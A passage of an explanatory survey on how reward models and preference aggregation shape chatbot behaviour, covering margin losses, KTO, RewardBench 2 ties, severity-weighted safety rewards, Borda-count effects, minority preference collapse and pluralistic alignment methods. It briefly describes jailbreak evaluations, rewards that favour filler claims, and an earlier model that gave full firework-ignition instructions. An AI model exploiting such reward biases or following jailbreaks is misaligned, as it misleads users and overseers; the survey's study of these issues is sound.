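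Annotators can also report how much better an answer is. In 2023, Meta collected such ratings for its language model Llama 2, using four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The loss for each pair became −ln σ(d − m), where *d* is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, and the margin *m* is larger for stronger preferences. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 2 has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap.

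Margins preserve some information about the size of a difference, but the developers chose the equal steps between them. An annotator might also call one joke "significantly better" than another because it is funnier, and one medical answer "significantly better" because the other could kill someone. Wang and colleagues instead use a fixed gap in the version of their model that learns only from comparisons. Besides a Bradley–Terry loss, it uses target scores that are centred on zero and always 1 apart. Two excellent answers therefore get the same pair of targets as two dangerous ones, provided that annotators preferred one answer in each pair.

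Judging answers one at a time can fix the constant for each prompt. If annotators mark each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and σ(*r*) is the probability of "acceptable", then adding 10 to all the scores for one prompt changes the predictions and worsens the fit. Safe RLHF, the constrained method described earlier, trains its cost model partly on labels of this kind, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

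*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses labels for single answers. It takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With *r* as DPO's score and *z* as the reference point, training maximises the average of

λ₁ σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer

λ₂ σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable answer

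Here β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two kinds of label. The reference point measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting model, so it doesn't mark a fixed level of harm. Because σ lies between 0 and 1, no undesirable answer can lower the objective by more than λ₂, however much harm it would cause. A developer who wants severe harms to count for more has to give them a larger weight.

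### Testing reward models on equally good answers

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. One area, *Ties*, has 102 prompts, each with several equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score for this area combines two requirements. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones, which don't have to tie exactly. Suppose a reward model gives 5 to red and 3 to green, which are both right, and 2 to brown, which is wrong. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the two right answers are 2 apart and green beats brown by only 1. A chatbot trained on these scores would gain more by switching from green to red than by switching from brown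 to green.

The first four rows below come from Malik and colleagues. The last is from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). A judge is a language model that rates or compares answers in response to a prompt.

| Model | Average over all six areas | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, a judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
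| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| Reward model built on Qwen3-1.7B, standard training | 28.7 | 6.1 |

The Skywork model had the highest average but not the highest score on Ties. Ties scores depended heavily on training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with two datasets. The best models trained on just one dataset scored 62.4 and 56.0 on Ties, while the best model trained on both scored 87.6. In 2026, very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored only 4.1 to 12.5 across four training methods.

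*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) both use RewardBench 2 but leave out its Ties subset because it doesn't fit their evaluations. A reward model can therefore do well in these evaluations without being tested on how it treats equally good answers.

### What breaks the tie

When two answers are equally good, a reward model's preference between them must come from something other than quality. Malik and colleagues found that reward models favour familiar text. When they had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did.

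Order can also matter when a judge sees the answers side by side, because it may favour whichever comes first. An ordinary reward model can't do this because it scores each answer separately. In *VERA* (2026), judges score each RewardBench 2 question four times, with the answers in a different order each time. In its analysis of safety failures, *VERA* counts a question as failed if the judge is wrong in any of the four orders, so a judge that is right only when the best answer comes first doesn't pass.

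Rewards that engineers design, rather than learn from human comparisons, can have similar biases. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several rewards meant to make language models more accurate and found that they favoured length, format or brevity instead. One of them, FactGRPO, rose as a response included more filler claims.

Benchmarks sometimes force a choice between equally good answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a RewardBench 2 item that asks for a Big Mac sauce recipe. Both answers give reasonable recipes, one detailed and one concise, but the benchmark marks one as wrong. Developers tend to treat ties as a defect in the reward model. *IRPM* (2026) describes a model that gave two answers the same rating in 8.2% of pairs on average. Averaging eight ratings per answer removed most of the ties. This helps if the first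 ratings were too coarse, but if the answers were equally good, it turns small random differences into a preference.

### Labelling harms by severity

A developer can ask annotators about severity directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity, from minor to severe. They also gathered 166,800 comparisons, in some of which annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately and in others weighed the two together. They used the data to train chatbots and a moderation system that responds to severity.

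Each level can cover very different harms. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a four-level scale on which "moderate" harm ranges from noticeable damage up to the death of an individual, while "severe" harm can involve mass casualties. A broken wrist and a death could therefore get the same label. The levels also only rank harms, so combining them requires weights. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, so one severe harm counts as much as three moderate ones. The ratio came from a search for weights that kept the benchmark's rankings stable. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that doctors or patients would accept three moderate harms to prevent one severe one.

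*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether models can rank violations by severity. Each model had to identify the safer of two candidates, each consisting of a prompt, a response and a guideline. The paper's own reward model, which was trained on examples ordered by severity, was the most accurate by a wide margin, and most of its advantage came from those examples. It was also the only model compared that had an explicit reward-modelling objective. The pairs in two of the three test sets were generated by the same method as its training data, so the paper doesn't claim that the result carries over to pairs generated in a completely different way.

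Accuracy on such pairs also counts every mistake equally, so a model that confuses two kinds of rude remark loses as much as one that prefers an overdose to a correct dose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes "harm-aware" accuracy, but it defines harm as damage to the chatbot's training, so the measure doesn't account for danger to a patient. A model that ranks a pair correctly may also get it wrong after small changes to the input. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models' safety judgements were generally fragile when it altered the text they had to judge.

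### Penalising unsafe answers by degree

OpenAI built severity into the reward itself. Its earlier models learned to answer a request or refuse it depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a different method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader rates how helpful an answer is, *h*, and another rates how well it follows a written safety policy, *s*. Both ratings lie between 0 and 1, and

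reward = h × s

A clear or severe violation has an *s* of 0, and a mild or borderline one has an intermediate value. The helpfulness rating also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. In one example, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a substance used in fireworks. The ratings below are only illustrative:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
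|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Safety standards and a checklist for a supplier | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full instructions, though it refused when the same question sounded more malicious. GPT-5 withheld the details, referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist.

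The formula doesn't give safety strict priority. An answer with *h* at 1 and *s* at 0.8 has a higher reward than a fully compliant answer with *h* at 0.7. The reward also can't go below 0, so instructions for a dangerous firework, instructions for a biological weapon and a harmless answer that helps nobody can all get the same reward.

This limits how cautious the reward can make a chatbot. Suppose a full answer has an *h* of 1 and will be either fully compliant or a severe violation, while a safe alternative has a reward of 0.6. By the earlier break-even formula, the full answer has the higher expected reward if the chance of a severe violation is below 40%, whether the question is about fireworks or biological weapons. The chance is probably close to 0 or 1 for most answers, since the policy is written down, but for the uncertain cases a developer would need another safeguard against the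 worst harms.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare GPT-5 with o3, and to compare two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on requests with both good and bad uses, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the smaller pair, the new training method improved safety on the first kind of request and left it about the same on malicious ones. The model trained with the new method also gave more helpful safe answers to malicious requests, by over a point on a four-point scale.

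The new models' unsafe answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower this percentage by making additional mild mistakes. The human ratings are more informative because they cover all answers. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated half as many answers as clearly unsafe for GPT-5 as for o3. In the smaller pair of models, they rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe for the newer model.

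GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the smaller pair is the better test. But even in that pair, OpenAI changed the worked examples, the reward for indirect help and the penalty for unsafe answers all at once. The improvement may come as much from teaching the model what to offer instead of a refusal as from grading violations by severity. *ALTSTEER* (2026) focuses only on what the model offers, adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

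## One score for people who disagree

OpenAI's safety ratings follow a single written policy, but most reward models learn from many people, who may want different things. Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and annotators compare a blunt answer (A), a balanced one (B) and a gentle one (C). Of the annotators, 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to them, with C's score set to 0:

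| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (balanced) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (gentle) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of annotators will prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins against every rival, so the answer with the most wins overall gets the highest score. Ranking candidates by their total wins is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

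B may well be the best choice, since nobody ranks it last. But its lead over A depends on including C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins. A also wins if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The developer therefore influences the winner by choosing which answers annotators compare and how often.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. Under these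 conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has the higher Borda count. Real training data meets the conditions only roughly, because developers have limited data and don't compare every possible answer equally often.

Annotators can manipulate this rule. If just over a third of the people who favour A falsely say they prefer C to B, B loses enough wins for A to come first.

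The rule also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same.

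Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, as this suggests, that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. The comparisons also don't provide the utilities that Harsanyi's weighted sum requires. The ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as simple carelessness might.

One experiment used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward model's training data doesn't include which instruction the annotator followed, so the instruction is hidden context. The experiment then tested the trained models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

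| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, because a harmful answer is often the more helpful one. The last two rows use a method described below. This experiment shows the effect of hidden context in real data, although the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values.

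To study differences between people more directly, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each one. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several. Retraining the model with larger margins for pairs on which ten simulated judgements agreed raised the correlation for questions with several correct answers to 0.63. The test is small, and both the human estimates and the simulated judgements are guesses about what a population would say.

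### When minority answers disappear

Training can remove the minority's answer from a chatbot's output even if the score records the disagreement perfectly. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, and the reward model reflects this by scoring the first slightly higher. A chatbot that only maximises this score gives the first answer every time. Adding more annotators or using a better reward model would not help, because the score already reflects the split accurately.

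Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from the *reference model* it started as, by subtracting a penalty for the difference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine what this does to minority views. With β as the size of the penalty, the best policy gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

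where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and β is 1, a 60–40 split in preferences produces a 60–40 split in answers. If β is 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the majority's answer appears 98% of the time.

The trained chatbot's answers also depend on how often the reference model gives each answer. Suppose people favour the first answer 70–30, but the reference model gives it only 5% of the time. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives it 11% of the time, even though most people prefer it. If the reference model never gives an answer, no reward can make the trained chatbot give it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which training virtually ignores a minority's preferences.

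They found that two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, often gave one of two sampled answers nearly all the probability before this training began. They suggest length may be the reason, because the probability of an exact wording falls with every added word. This possibility weakens the result as evidence about opinions, because a long answer and a short one can express the same view, and a model can express a minority view in many wordings that are each improbable.

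Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which replaces the usual penalty with the entropy bonus described earlier, at a temperature of 1. If people's preferences split 60–40 between two answers, the chatbot then produces those answers in the same ratio, regardless of how likely each was under the reference model. Used alone, the method rewards meaningless text, so the practical version applies it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. The divergence between the chatbot's choices and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. In one setting, where the gain was smaller, Llama's answers also became about twice as long.

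Matching the split in annotators' choices is a sensible goal when they differ in taste, but not when some of them are wrong. In the earlier example, 10% of annotators chose the overdose, so a chatbot that matched the split would recommend it in one answer out of ten.

Evidence also suggests that trained chatbots handle disagreement badly. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully recognised and handled the difficulty, and 27.2% did so at least partly. Some collapsed several parties' positions into a single mainstream answer. However, the prompts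 were synthetic, and the test measured how a model dealt with conflict in one response, not how much its answers varied across many. It therefore gives only indirect support for the idea that minority answers have disappeared.

### Keeping a distribution of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, the method in the last two rows of the table above, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version estimates a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer and predicts choices with the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models. The version in the table instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

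The spread shows where judgements conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that the answers explained. In the version with means and spreads, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. So the method detected the mixture without knowing which instruction each annotator had followed.

A chatbot still needs a rule for acting on a distribution of scores. A cautious rule ranks each answer by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, and this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. The rule suits jailbreaks, where one side of the disagreement is about serious harm. It works badly for the Pell Grant, because mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most users and 50 to the rest. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, the cautious rule leaves it out. Whoever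 chooses the rule decides when to treat disagreement as a warning and when to treat it as a sign that a minority has a strong need. The spread of scores alone can't settle this, since it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to learn a separate reward for each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a bound on how badly a single reward must fit any one group. If η is the group's share of the population, the distance between the single reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

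ε(1 − η)/(4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are and D limits the size of the features the reward model uses. The bound is larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

The method starts with a fixed number of reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains one chatbot for everyone. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to serve that group better.

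In one test, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two goals are compatible, so this problem was easier than choosing between a blunt answer and a gentle one.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on such a reward beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons judged by the majority's tastes and 45.1% judged by the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues' method won 57.5% and 60%, but it seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. The fairer comparison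 is with a single reward trained on an equal mixture, which won 56% and 52%. With only 50 prompts, the eight-point difference on the minority's tastes is about four answers.

The developer has to choose the number of groups. With only two, the method might combine several small minorities that have little in common. If there are many, a tiny group with extreme demands can determine the chatbot's behaviour for everyone.

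The method also has to compare reward levels between groups, but each group's scores include an unknown constant, just as each prompt's do. If the minority's constant happens to be high, the method might never count the minority as worst off.

### Choosing a voting rule

Ordinary reward models already follow the Borda count, but a developer could choose a voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, describes them by their *axioms*, the properties a rule always has. One well-known axiom, from the Marquis de Condorcet, is that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Borda count violates this in the story example by choosing B over A. A weaker axiom is that an option should not win if it loses a majority vote against each of the others. The Borda count satisfies this axiom, so it never puts C first.

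*Nash learning from human feedback* follows a rule called *maximal lotteries*, which satisfies both. Two imaginary players each pick an answer, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer their answer minus the share who prefer the other player's. The rule picks a mixture of answers that no opponent can beat on average. In the story example, it picks A every time. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer loses to one other by two to one, and the rule chooses each a third of the time.

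In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility such rules can lose. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where β now measures how reliably people choose what is better for them.

This randomness helps because it reveals something about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9 to the 60% who favour A, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to the other 40%. If β is 5, the first group chooses B nearly four times in ten, and the second group almost always does. Only 38% of all comparisons favour A, so B wins the majority vote. B also has the higher average utility, at 0.94 against 0.6. If β is very large, everyone in the first group chooses A, and the comparisons no longer show that their preference is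 slight.

*Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

The bound on distortion is about 1.3 when β is 2 and 5 when β is 10. Nash learning achieves this bound with enough data. When β is large, the usual method's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β if the chatbot must stay close to its reference model. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

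Nash learning also disadvantages minorities. With only two answers and no reference model, it always gives the one favoured in most comparisons, even if the majority is only 51%. Although it doesn't maximise a fixed score, it can remove the minority's answer as completely as a reward model does.

### Letting the user steer

A chatbot can give different answers to users who want different things. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that treats all users the same has an average utility of 0.5, while one that knows each user's type can reach 1.

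Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that responds to the groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so a user might be both a student and a doctor. The method keeps a mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures that apply to a user, and updates them from that user's single comparison. This avoids training a separate policy for every combination of groups, which would be impractical because ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations. With enough data, the method simultaneously gives every group the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

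The test used people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture of coffees would have been 8% better on average than what the policy served, and 28% better than what Nash learning served. The comparisons used in training were simulated from the ratings, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer.

The method requires someone to define the groups in advance and the system to know each user's group when it answers. A group that makes up 1% of users needs 50 times as many total comparisons as one that makes up half, for the same guarantee. If group membership doesn't help predict what users want, the worst case is no better than before.

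Users could also choose their own trade-off from a set of trained policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that apologises when the user seems displeased, revises its estimate of what they want and switches policy. But most such methods work efficiently with only a few objectives, usually two to four, and one well-known theory of human values lists ten. The data is also limited. PRISM, a dataset that Vamplew and colleagues consider a major step forward, is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

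Steering works less well when an answer affects other people. A user's preference for insulting stories about a neighbour shouldn't alone decide what the system writes, so the designer again needs a rule that covers everyone involved. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two rules that favour people who would otherwise do badly. The *generalised Gini* rule sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. *Nash social welfare* multiplies the utilities of n people together and takes the nth root. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 4 and 10, and another gives each of them 6. With Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the equal policy scores higher, by 6 to 5.8. Under Nash social welfare, the unequal one scores higher, by 6.3 to 6. Somebody therefore has to choose between the two rules, even though both are meant to promote fairness.

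### Who sets the weights?

Annotators often set the weights without anyone noticing. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks a chatbot for health advice. An annotator who puts accuracy first will prefer a different answer from one who puts reassurance first, but the data records only which answer they chose.

For two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues worked out which answer each written principle favoured and compared this with what annotators chose. They found that annotators had a great deal of freedom and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models could learn the annotators' priorities closely, but chatbots trained with those reward models did not necessarily follow them. A developer who publishes a list of principles therefore discloses only part of what the system learns, because the priorities among those principles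 are implicit in thousands of choices that annotators did not explain.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basis for alignment. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a comparison records only the result. Two annotators may choose the same answer for reasons that would lead them to choose differently in the next case. Many comparisons also don't express overall preferences. In the jailbreak experiment, an annotator who followed the harmlessness instructions was judging which answer did less harm, not which answer a chatbot should give. Adding that judgement to someone else's view of helpfulness combines answers to two different questions.

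They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. People with opposed values can sometimes agree on a standard. Supporters and opponents of a law might both accept that a chatbot should explain each side's case when asked, even though each would prefer a chatbot that argued for their own. Different systems could also follow different standards, so some disagreements would not have to be settled in favor of one side.

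One reply is that any deployed system has to act. A chatbot must either answer a question or refuse, and either choice will suit some people better than others. Negotiators may also disagree about the standard, and then they need a voting rule or someone with the authority to decide. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that people who accept the same principles can still apply them differently. Padmakumar and colleagues add that choosing between two answers is cheap and much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers will probably keep using such comparisons.

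The reply is right that a system must settle on some behaviour, but that doesn't mean the behaviour should maximise an average of preferences. A negotiated standard can protect a minority from being outvoted on every question, and it gives people reasons they can challenge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is less useful where the parties cannot agree, or where the standard permits several answers that matter differently to different people. In those cases, developers still have to choose among the methods above, and comparisons may be their best evidence of what people want.
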